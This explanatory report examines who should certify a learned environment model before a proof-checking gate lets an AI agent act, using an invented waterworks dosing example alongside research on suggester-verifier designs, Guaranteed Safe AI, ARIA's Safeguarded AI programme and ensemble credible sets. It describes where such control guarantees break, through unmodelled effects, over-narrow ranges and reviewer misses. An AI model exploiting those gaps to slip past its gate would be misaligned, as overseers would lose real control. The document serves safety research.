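# Who certifies a learned environment model before it can gate an agent's actions

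## What the gate does and why its environment model needs a certifier

An AI agent is a program that picks actions and carries them out, such as setting a valve, moving money or rewriting software. Some designs split this job between two components. The *proposer* searches for actions but cannot carry them out. It submits each action with a mathematical proof that the action is acceptable, and a much simpler component, the *gate*, checks the proof before anything happens. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is very hard, so engineers can rely on the gate without trusting or even understanding the proposer.

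A proof about the outside world has to start from a description of that world. This description, called the *environment model* (many authors write "world model"), is a mathematical account of what happens after each possible action. Engineers can sometimes write it by hand from known physics. Where they cannot, a machine-learning system has to produce it from data, and the result may be something no person can easily read. Before a gate can rely on such a model, a *certifier* has to vouch for it. The certifier can be a person, body or procedure, and researchers disagree about what a good one would be.

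### Proposer, proof and default

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe the full design, which they call a "suggester-verifier architecture". Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a centre of what its members call agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Their agent makes an observation o and must choose an action a. It has a fallback policy, a fixed rule that names a default action for every observation. A function EU gives the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking a given action after a given observation.

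The proposer (their "suggester") reads the observation and returns either an error or an action a with a formal proof of the statement

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action for o).

That is, a is at least as good as the default. The proof must be in a fixed formal theory, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. The gate checks the proof, and the agent takes action a if the proof is valid, or the default if it is faulty or missing. Either way, the agent does at least as well as its default, provided that what the theory proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting with "do nothing" as the default.

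Kumar and Fallenstein's (2017) slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, give the whole design in three lines of pseudocode: run the suggester, check its proof, and output either the suggester's command or the default. The purpose of the design is to have a verifier they label "simple, trustworthy" check a suggester they label "sophisticated, untrusted".

The pattern has since become practical for software. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes systems in which a language model proposes changes to a program along with proofs, and only a small proof-checking kernel has to be trusted. Her demonstration is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can rewrite its own rules if a proof shows that everything it did before still works. The gate accepted a change that gave meaning to a number used in place of a function, so that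 the expression (2 3 4) now evaluates to 24. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numeric result. But here the gate controls changes to a program, and a formal definition determines what that program will do next, so nobody has to measure its behavior.

### Where the environment model comes in

In the 2014 design the environment model is tucked away inside EU, a function that, as Fallenstein and Soares note, contains essentially all of the agent's model of its environment. The agent never has to calculate EU. It only needs a definition of the function, so that there is something to prove theorems about. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, brought the premise into the open by writing the environment as a causal graph, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The statement to prove becomes

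E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := default action for o)],

where do(A := a) means "set the action to a and follow the arrows from there". Redraw one arrow and an action may lose its proof, or gain one that it should not have.

The agent-foundations researchers had little cause to ask who certifies the graph. Their test world was Botworld, a grid of programmable robots, and Kumar and Fallenstein report that each proof has to carry an internal copy of it. That copy can be exact because the researchers wrote the world's rules themselves. They focused instead on whether an agent can trust the proofs of a successor that reasons in the same logic, which theorems of Gödel and Löb make surprisingly hard. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed realistic world-models as a separate open problem in their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.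 They also did not propose the proof-checking agent as a design for real agents. In a later abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, they wrote that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs as the best formal stand-in available for abstract reasoning.

### A waterworks with a gate

Outside Botworld the copy is never exact. In an invented waterworks, an AI agent sets the chlorine dose for a fresh batch of water every hour. Each batch stands in a tank for ten hours, while part of the chlorine reacts away, and then flows into the town's pipes. The gate allows a dose only if there is a proof that the chlorine concentration stays between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre the whole time.

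Both limits come from US drinking-water rules. The floor is in the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations, under which water entering the distribution system may not contain less than 0.2 mg/L of disinfectant for more than four hours. The ceiling of 4.0 mg/L for chlorine appears in J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024). The invented gate is stricter than the law because it allows no time below the floor.

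Suppose the learned environment model is a single formula: a dose d leaves a concentration of d × exp(−kt) after t hours. The learner has inferred from the plant's winter records that the decay rate k is between 0.05 and 0.10 per hour. The proposer suggests a dose of 1 mg/L. Under the model, the concentration never exceeds 1 mg/L, and between 0.37 and 0.61 mg/L remains after ten hours. The proof is short and valid, so the gate allows the dose.

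Then a hot week raises k to 0.20, and the water reaches the town with 0.14 mg/L of chlorine, below the floor. The proof is still valid, but it showed only that the dose is safe if k lies between 0.05 and 0.10. When k is outside that range, the proof doesn't show whether the dose is safe or unsafe. A dose of 3 mg/L would have passed the same gate and arrived at 0.41 mg/L, safe by luck. A model that contradicts itself would be worse still. If, say, a learned part and a hand-written part implied different values of k, the gate would pass every dose, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

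Verified software already has well-known cases of this. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, point out that a proof applies to the formal model of a system, not to the deployed system. Proofs about computer memory commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to that cell. Row-hammer attacks break this assumption, so the machine is vulnerable even though the theorem still holds for the model. The Spectre attack of January 2018 similarly exploited a processor feature that the obvious model of the cache leaves out, and Murray and van Oorschot see no guarantee that another such feature won't be found the following year.

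Omissions like these are hard to foresee. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search program had to build an oscillator. The program turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A model of the board that included only the features anyone thought relevant would not have included a radio, so no proof from that model could have ruled one out.

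Learned models pose a further problem because predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*. A model that has learned to predict success at a task may treat two situations as the same even though they differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. In the waterworks, that variable could be water temperature. A model that ignores it may do very well on average over a year and still fail in the same week every August.

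The default also needs thought, because doing nothing would send out undosed water. Under the eCFR, a plant can meet part of its duty with an automatic shut-off, but if the state finds that a shut-off would endanger health or interfere with fire protection, the plant must have redundant equipment instead. So the default in the waterworks is a fixed dose of 2 mg/L and an alarm to the operator on duty. By the decay formula, this dose stays within limits for any k up to about 0.23, which covers the hot week. The default therefore depends on an environment model too, though a much less demanding one. Using it every hour would waste chlorine and make the water taste of it, which is why the town wants a proposer.

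### The trusted base

In computer security, the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For a gated agent, it helps to define the *trusted base* more broadly, as everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold and that nothing else in the system checks.

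The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, have published such an inventory, *What the Proofs Assume*. It lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers leave two assumptions off the list because they are of a different kind: that the axioms of the logic are consistent, and that the proof-checking software checks this proof correctly. They advise readers who doubt the proof to worry instead about the listed assumptions, which they consider "much more likely to cause problems". They add that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and that people have to validate these by means other than proof.

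In the waterworks, the trusted base consists of the proof checker and the computer it runs on, the sensors and the dosing pump, the two limits, the default dose, and the environment model. The proposer is outside it. If everything in the base is correct, the worst a bad proposer can do is waste some chlorine.

Unlike most items in the base, a learned environment model is neither small nor designed by people for its purpose. Wang and colleagues contrast it with a physics simulator, which may come with stated conditions of validity; a learned simulator comes with assumptions about its data and how far it generalises, which are much harder to write down. People who work on this disagree most about whether learning removes any of the trust required, or only moves it from the model to the training procedure and its data.

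The gate is still useful because it narrows what reviewers have to check. Murray and van Oorschot quote a description of the seL4 proof as taking 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so that reviewers can spend their time on what is left. A gate likewise lets reviewers set aside the proposer, which may be a very large and opaque AI system. The remaining doubt is about the environment model, so the certifier has to examine that model.

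### The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, and its six levels

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the pattern into a general programme for AI safety. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and they name water supplies among the infrastructure that it could protect. The framework has three parts:

- The environment model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. A set leaves room for ignorance, such as a k somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10.
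- The *safety specification* is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It gives each combination of agent behaviour and environment model a value between 0 and 1.
- The verifier calculates or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the value falls in a permitted range. A full proof is the best case, but a sound upper bound on the probability of harm also counts.

The model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible, but it need not describe the whole world. How much detail it needs depends on what Dalrymple and colleagues call the system's context of use. They rank environment models by how much safety each kind would provide if built successfully.

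| Level | Environment model | Part played by learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the code | The agent learns, but there is no separate model to inspect |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | All of it comes from learning |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature | All of it comes from learning, with human-made models as a check |
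| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Optional: a learner may draft what the experts audit |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Optional: a learned model can get here if it passes the extra checks |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None |

Learning can thus be used at any level from 1 to 4. Dalrymple and colleagues say that one method, in which a language model writes the environment model as a readable program, could produce Level 2, Level 3 or possibly Level 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. The same program moves up the scale once experts have audited it. Since the scale partly ranks certification, and a learned model's level already depends on who has examined it and how, the level does not settle who certifies the model.

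Hand-made models are often not an option. Engineers have built them for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a sufficiently accurate model of an economy, an ecosystem or the human users of a system entirely by hand. Physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from fundamental laws. The decay rate in the tank is a simpler example, since it depends on what the river carried that week. A position paper, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), therefore calls for models that agents learn from experience and that remain open to formal analysis, with the learner building a symbolic version for the verifier as it learns. The paper supports this proposal with separate results, such as models with a measurable abstraction error,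 but the combined system is still a goal.

### What a small error does over many doses

The framework answers the objection that every model is somewhat wrong by including the error in its safety guarantee. A footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues gives the simplest way to do this. Let e be an upper bound on the probability that the model is wrong at any one step, given that it was right at all the steps before. The model is then right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e, at both of the first two steps with probability at least (1 − e)^2, and at all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n. As long as the model is right, the real water does something that the model allows, and the proof covers everything that the model allows. A proven policy therefore stays safe over n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n.

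In the waterworks example, e = 0.001 means an error in at most one dose in a thousand. The guarantee is then about 0.90 over 100 doses, which take a little more than four days, and about 0.37 over 1,000 doses, which take six weeks.

Those figures are lower bounds rather than forecasts, since the water can be fine even when the model is wrong. With k at 0.11, for example, the prediction fails but the batch still arrives with 0.33 mg/L. The figures also depend on the condition "given that it was right at all the steps before". If e bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, without that condition, the worst possible pattern of errors reduces the guarantee to 1 − n × e, which is still 0.90 for 100 doses but zero for 1,000.

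Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, valued proofs because, if their axioms are true, they add no significant new chance of failure at each step. He was writing about an AI that modifies its own code inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. In the waterworks, however, the learned model is one of the axioms, and it reintroduces a chance of failure with every dose.

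The formula also takes e as given. To guarantee 1,000 doses with probability 0.99, the town would need an e of about one in 100,000. At one dose an hour, that is about one error every eleven years, and somebody has to justify a figure that low.

### Evidence, judge and use

The question "Who certifies the model?" combines three things that can vary separately: the evidence, the judge who decides whether that evidence is enough, and the use for which the judge admits the model. The evidence might be a chemist's reading of the decay formula or a comparison with last summer's measurements. The judge might be the plant's own engineer, an outside laboratory, a public regulator, or a script that compares an error rate with a threshold. The use might be hourly dosing between November and March with water from this river. The winter model may be good for that but worthless for August or for the next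 town.

People who agree about one of these may well disagree about another. Two engineers can both accept the summer measurements as the right evidence, while one of them thinks the company selling the model should not judge it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to other safety-critical industries, where the developer has to state every assumption behind a safety claim and the regulator can then challenge it. That arrangement settles who judges but not what kind of evidence they need. A *certificate* should record all three. It is a judgement that a given model is good enough for a given use, with its evidence, its limits and the conditions under which it expires.

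Supporters of different certifiers mostly start from the evidence for trusting a model, which they draw from four sources. In human scientific review, experts read the model and test its claims as they would those of any scientific theory. Agreement among independently trained learners means that a prediction counts only if several of them make it. Held-out testing compares the model's predictions with real outcomes not used in its training. Provenance is the record of where the training data came from and what the developers did with it during training.

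## The case for human scientific review

Under human scientific review, water chemists would review the waterworks model before the gate could use it. They would identify the model's assumptions, compare it with what they already know, and decide where it stops being valid.

The main argument for human scientific review is that data alone do not identify the right model. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns models from logs of an agent's past actions, and notes that many different programs can reproduce the same log. One program may store every logged situation with its outcome, while another contains a few general rules. Both get a perfect score on the log, but a person who reads them can see which one might work in a new situation. A chemist also knows things that the log doesn't contain. The plant's winter records include no hot week, but any chemist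 expects the chlorine to react faster in warm water.

Human review requires a learner whose output people can read, such as equations, a causal graph or a probabilistic program (one that makes random choices, so that each run gives one possible future). Language models now write many of these programs. Dalrymple and colleagues think the programs may be readable by default if the language model learned from human-written code. They also suggest steering learners towards theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

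### A model made of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a learner of this kind for two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past skulls and ladders to reach a key.

The learner starts from a recording of less than a minute of play. A language model looks at a few frames at a time and writes short Python programs, each of which captures one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system turns each program's output into a probability distribution, with a peak at the predicted value and a little noise elsewhere. Where a program has no prediction about some feature, its distribution for that feature is flat. The full model multiplies the distributions together:

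p(next observation | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the distribution from program i, and θᵢ is its weight. Multiplying by a flat distribution changes nothing, so a program about skulls has no effect on the predicted walking speed. The learner chooses the weights that make the recording most probable and deletes programs whose weight is too low. It repeats this as the agent plays and collects more data.

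A planner using the PoE-World model was the only method in the comparison to reach the key. It also reached the key in a rearranged version of the game for which it had no recording. It was unreliable, succeeding in five of nine attempts at the original and four of nine at the rearranged version. A standard reinforcement-learning agent never got the key, even after 20 million steps. That agent did better in Pong, where it won by 17 points on average after 20 million steps, while the PoE-World planner, with at most 3,000 steps, lost by 12.

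On 1,000 random test frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the PoE-World model predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes a single program for the whole environment, did so 10% of the time. Its program was under 100 lines long and let the player fly around the map, so a reviewer could have rejected it in one sitting. The PoE-World model is more than 4,000 lines long. Each of its small programs is easy to read, but a prediction depends on every program that covers the relevant feature and on all their weights. A certifier would also have to examine the separate object detector that the model relies on, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch by hand for each game.

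### What a reviewer checks

A reviewer would naturally start with the list of variables. The waterworks formula contains a dose, a time and a decay rate k, but no temperature, and a chemist would object to the omission within minutes.

Human reviewers can also catch errors in a model's mechanisms. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan et al., 2026) describes a system that learned a causal graph for a simulated coffee shop. Each candidate graph was scored on how well it fitted the data, how few arrows it used, and how probable a language model found "yes" when asked whether the arrows agreed with a written description of the shop. The winning graph included a real effect that the description had left out, which is that satisfied customers bring in more customers the same day. Despite both the data and the language model, it also included a spurious arrow between the coffee stock and the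 milk stock, perhaps because busy days use up both. Anyone who has worked in a café would remove that arrow, but a planner that relied on it might try to change one stock by buying the other.

The reviewer also has to settle the domain of validity, which for the waterworks formula is this river in winter.

The last check, fit with published models, does not require reading the learned model at all. It is the test that defines Level 2 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, and it suits learners that spread their credence over many theories. By Bayes' rule, the credence in a theory T after seeing data D is

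P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D).

Suppose the chemists' published models have k rising with temperature. If the river stays near 5 °C all winter, those models predict the winter records about as well as a constant k does, so P(D | T) is about the same for both. If the learner's initial probability for the temperature models was 30%, it should therefore still be about 30%. If it has fallen to one in a million, the data cannot explain the drop, so the fault must lie in the learner's starting assumptions or its search. This check only works where scientists have already published a good model.

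### Ranges in place of predictions

A chemist who insists on accounting for temperature can't say what k will be next August, but may be confident that it won't exceed 0.25 per hour. A model that allows every k up to 0.25 is an *over-approximation* because it includes everything that could happen and probably some things that couldn't. Approving it is easier because the reviewer only has to decide whether anything could happen outside the range. If the range is too wide, the town wastes chlorine, but nobody gets unsafe water.

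A bound can be too cautious to be useful. If k can be as high as 0.25, a dose needs to be at least 0.2 × e^2.5, or about 2.44 mg/L, to stay above the floor for ten hours. The ceiling is 4 mg/L, so the gate can pass doses from 2.44 to 4. If a more cautious chemist sets the bound at 0.30, the minimum becomes 0.2 × e^3, or about 4.02 mg/L, which is above the ceiling. No dose can then be proved to stay within both limits, and the plant runs on its default all year.

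Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle human behaviour in the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Instead, they would use *nondeterminism* in the computer-science sense, where the environment model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

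Suppose the night operator at a waterworks sometimes adds chlorine by hand, up to 1 mg/L per batch. If the operator adds nothing, the agent's dose must be at least 2.44 mg/L. If the operator adds the full amount at the start, the agent's dose must be at most 3 mg/L. Doses between 2.44 and 3 mg/L are therefore safe whatever the operator adds within that limit, so nobody has to predict the operator's choice. Someone still has to decide that 1 mg/L is the most an operator can add. If the set of possible operator actions included everything someone with access to the chlorine store might do, no dose would be safe.

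Learned programs can over-approximate unintentionally. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that their model tends to allow too many futures because the game is too complex to simulate exactly. For example, it predicts a generic downward path where the real game has detailed rules for landing. This tendency doesn't guarantee that the model covers every real outcome, and they also had the learner add hard constraints that exclude physically impossible scenes. The constraints helped the planner, which reached the key in only two of nine attempts without them. In a gate, however, each constraint could wrongly exclude something that can really happen, leaving it out of the proof, so a reviewer short of time should probably read the constraints first.

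### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on tools for this kind of review. Dalrymple designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which are gates as this report uses the term.

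The programme has since changed course. In an interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He was about to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, but thought he would probably choose none, because he now expected general models to acquire most of the abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that work and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Eight cybersecurity projects are now receiving £22 million, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

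Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. She also gives a political reason for the change. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. She argues that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. One strand of the programme is therefore developing software that shows reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, in the hope that a small human team could audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents.

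This is easier to try in cybersecurity than on a river, because people designed the software and hardware and wrote down how they should behave. The thesis still lists water and wastewater operations among possible later uses. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that proofs may have to establish consistency rather than correctness. Scientists would then still have to judge whether the model is correct.

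### How many errors expert readers find

The best measurements of how well expert reviewers find errors come from medical journals. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) reports a trial in which researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers of the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

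These figures probably understate what the reviewers could have found. One participant in an earlier *BMJ* experiment recalled, in a letter to Times Higher Education, listing three fatal flaws, which were enough to reject the paper, and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. The reviewer of an environment model would have more time and could run the model as well as read it. Even so, a detection rate of about 30% is a poor starting point for a certificate that has to support an error rate of one in 100,000.

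Adding reviewers helps less than it might seem. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of spotting a given error, it takes nine of them to have more than a 95% chance of catching it. If there are nine such errors, the chance that those nine reviewers catch them all is only about 69%. Even that estimate is generous because it assumes independence, and an error that is hard for one chemist to see is usually hard for others too.

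### Errors in assumptions that people wrote

Software verification provides a second test, because its proofs also rest on assumptions that people wrote and reviewed. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proven protocols and found none, but they found 16 elsewhere: two in the specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the shim layer, the code that connects the proven part to the network and the operating system. The proofs rely on an unproven description of how this layer behaves, and that description is a small, handwritten environment model.

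One of these bugs came from running an algorithm that assumes a reliable network over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server overwrite new data with old, so that a user saw the reply to a request but not the request. The systems were research prototypes, and the sample is small, but studies of other verified software report the same pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces the problems in a compiler with a correctness proof to its specification and unverified parts, and none to the verified ones. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes mistakes in specifications that survived code review, some for years.

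The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found lend some support to human review. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) classifies them as errors in the formal specifications and proofs, not in the original descriptions of the protocols. The parts with the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. Any network engineer knows that UDP can duplicate packets, so one who read the relevant page might well have caught the bug involving duplicate packets.

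Later evidence is less comforting. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) studied systems in which a learned component decides who may do what, while a small trusted shield refuses every request on a hand-written deny list. One of the researchers and three language models, all versions of Claude, each wrote deny rules from plain-English descriptions of five public access policies. A program then compared each rule with every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy.

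Many of the rules accurately restated an explicit restriction in the text. Of these, 16 of the researcher's 23 and 63 of the language models' 109 blocked requests that the policy allows. Without the check, the four deny lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of all permitted requests in the two policies that contain such restrictions. Another 12 of the language models' rules blocked nothing. For example, one text restricted "registered private receivers", but no private receiver in that system was registered.

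The usual cause was a sentence that is true only in its own part of the document. "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices" sounds absolute, but a later rule lets auditors read invoices. A reviewer of an environment model can make the same mistake by approving "k lies between 0.05 and 0.10" without noticing that it comes from a chapter about winter.

The audit is limited evidence about scientists. It had only one human rule-writer, who had also seen the results. Its errors made the system too strict, but an error in an environment model can also make a system too lax. The audit does show that reading carefully one sentence at a time is not enough.

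### Help for the reviewers

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's remedy is an exhaustive search for counterexamples. On a 2014 laptop, it took about a tenth of a second to check all the researcher's rules, and the rules that passed blocked no permitted request. Random testing would have been much weaker, because a rule with 400 counterexamples among 600,000 requests has about an even chance of passing a test on 1,000 randomly chosen requests. But the search was conclusive only because the researchers had the complete policy to compare the rules with, and nobody has a complete list of what the river will do.

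For a learned model, then, the search has to use partial references, such as the plant's records or a published theory. Bai and colleagues automate the comparison with records. Their system runs a candidate program on logged episodes, shows a language model the worst mismatches, and accepts a rewritten program only if it makes fewer or less severe errors on logs set aside for this purpose. An agent using the program completed 72.9% of its tasks with this repair loop and 65.0% without it.

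Counterexamples are also easier for people to check than the model itself. A chemist may never find the faulty line in a 4,000-line model, but will quickly reject a prediction that hot and cold water lose chlorine at the same rate.

AI systems could also do some of the reading. Journal review offers a modest precedent. Chauvin et al. (2019) found that trained early-career researchers with a checklist tool were more likely than the usual reviewers to notice inadequate reporting in clinical trials, though they also raised more false alarms. AI readers need checking themselves. In the access-control audit, even the largest of the three models, Claude Opus 5.5, got half of its restriction rules wrong. Reviewers can confirm a counterexample from an AI system by running the model, but they have no comparable way to confirm its report that it found nothing. Ammann lists how far the programme can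 rely on AI as an open question.

Modular models are easier to read because reviewers can take one small program at a time and don't have to reread the others when one changes. But as with the invoice rule, each program can be right in its own context while the combination is wrong, so reviewers also have to examine what the programs predict together.

### Readability and accuracy

Opponents of human review often say that readable models are less accurate. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes roughly this tradeoff, in which neural networks trained on data reproduce an environment closely but are hard to verify, while programs are easy to verify but somebody has to build one for each environment. Bai and colleagues compared the two kinds in seven text-based environments, including mazes, online shopping and household tasks. They measured how closely the predicted text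 matched the real text (on a scale from 0 to 1) and how many tasks an agent completed when it used the predictions to choose its actions.

| Source of predictions | Match with real text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (Word2World) | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| Program (WorldCoder) | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| Programs (PoE-World) | 0.63 | 69.3% |
| Program (PatchWorld) | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld program with a table of memorised texts | 0.69 | 72.9% |
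| None: the agent acts without looking ahead | n/a | 74.4% |

The neural network predicted the text best but was the least useful for choosing actions, so using a readable program instead did not clearly hurt performance here. However, the best program beat an agent with no environment model by only two percentage points. In the household tasks, it completed 6%, while the agent with no model completed 17.5%.

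A gate needs a range of outcomes that is sure to contain the real one but narrow enough for some action to pass, and neither measure provides this. With k up to 0.25, a one-line formula that any chemist can check is enough for the waterworks, and a more accurate neural model would mainly save chlorine. If the narrowest range the chemists can honestly approve goes up to 0.30, no dose passes and the conflict becomes serious. The town can then keep its default, or it can use a more precise model that its chemists can't read and look for another reason to trust it.

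## The case for agreement among independently trained learners

The case for human review begins with the fact that data alone do not identify the right model. Supporters of agreement among learners accept this but argue that a gate does not need the right model if it keeps every model the data have not ruled out. The town trains several learners separately on the plant's records and counts a model as credible if it explains those records reasonably well. The gate passes a dose only if every credible model predicts that the dose is safe, so nobody has to read the models.

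The approach helps most in situations that the records don't cover. Two models may fit the winter records equally well and still disagree about a hot week. The gate can detect the disagreement before the plant has ever had a hot week, and fall back on the default dose.

### Votes, averages and the most pessimistic model

Most of the mathematics treats the learners as competing *theories* inside one ideal Bayesian learner. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior as data come in. A handful of separately trained neural networks is a computationally feasible substitute for this ideal learner, a small sample from a much larger range of theories.

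In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024, revised 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the correct member may be outvoted. If it averages the members' risk estimates, many low estimates can dilute the correct high one. But if it adopts the highest estimate, that figure will be at least as high as the correct member's.

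Suppose the waterworks learner has three theories of how the decay rate depends on temperature, called Constant, Mild and Steep. Given the winter records, the theories have different posterior probabilities. On the first warm day, the proposer suggests a dose, and each theory gives a probability that the batch will go outside the permitted limits.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
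| Constant: temperature has no effect | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Mild: warm water loses chlorine slightly faster | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Steep: warm water loses chlorine much faster | 0.05 | 0.4 |

If the gate accepts risks of up to 0.05, a majority vote passes the dose by two to one. The posterior-weighted average risk is 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.021, so the dose passes under that rule too. But if Steep is true, the real risk is 0.4, nearly twenty times the average.

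A high posterior probability is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains a result known as false confidence. If the true value is fixed and the prior also spreads over other values, there is always some region that excludes the true value but has a 95% posterior probability in almost every dataset.

### The credible set

Taking the highest estimate from every conceivable theory would block everything, because some far-fetched theory predicts disaster from any dose. Bengio and colleagues therefore use a cut-off α between 0 and 1. Rank the theories by posterior, from highest to lowest, and keep a running total. The nth theory is in the credible set if

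P(Tₙ | D) ≥ α × [P(T₁ | D) + … + P(Tₙ | D)],

where D is the data so far. With α = 0.1, Mild stays in because 0.25 is more than 0.1 × 0.95. Steep drops out because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1, and the highest remaining risk is 0.002. With α = 0.04, Steep stays in and the highest risk is 0.4. A small change in the cut-off has changed the answer by a factor of 200.

The theorem limits how large α may be. Let T* be the true theory, P(T*) its prior probability, and δ the chance of failure that the town will accept. If

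α < δ × P(T*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, the true risk is no higher than the highest risk predicted by any theory in the credible set. If the three theories started with equal priors of 1/3 and δ is 0.05, α has to be below about 0.017. Steep must stay in, and the gate must reject the dose. A town that insisted on α = 0.1 would need a δ above 0.3, so it would have to accept up to a 30% chance that the true theory drops out at some point.

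The town can escape this caution by collecting evidence, though more winter records would not help. Suppose the chemists warm a beaker of river water and measure the chlorine, and the result is four times as probable under Constant and Mild as under Steep. Steep's posterior falls from 0.05 to about 0.013. With α = 0.016, Steep drops out and the dose passes with a bound of 0.002.

δ is counted only once, however many doses the gate checks, whereas in the earlier calculation with an error rate e, the chance of a wrong model grew with every dose. If the gate rejects every dose with a bound above C, the chance of leaving the limits at least once in n doses is at most δ + n × C. For 1,000 doses with δ = 0.05 and C = 0.00001, this maximum is 0.06.

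### Why the true theory stays in the set

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. W is large when the learner assigns the true theory a very low probability. When the data come from the true theory, W does not rise in expectation.

Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 0.5, so W is 2, and the next measurement will be either high or low. The true theory gives "high" a probability of 0.8, and its rival gives it 0.4. After a high result, the true theory's posterior is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3, and W falls to 1.5. After a low result, the posterior is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 1/4, and W rises to 4. High results come up 80% of the time, so the expected value of W is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as its starting value.

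The same thing happens with any number of theories. By Bayes' rule, a result z changes W to

W × Σⱼ P(Tⱼ | D) Pⱼ(z) / P*(z),

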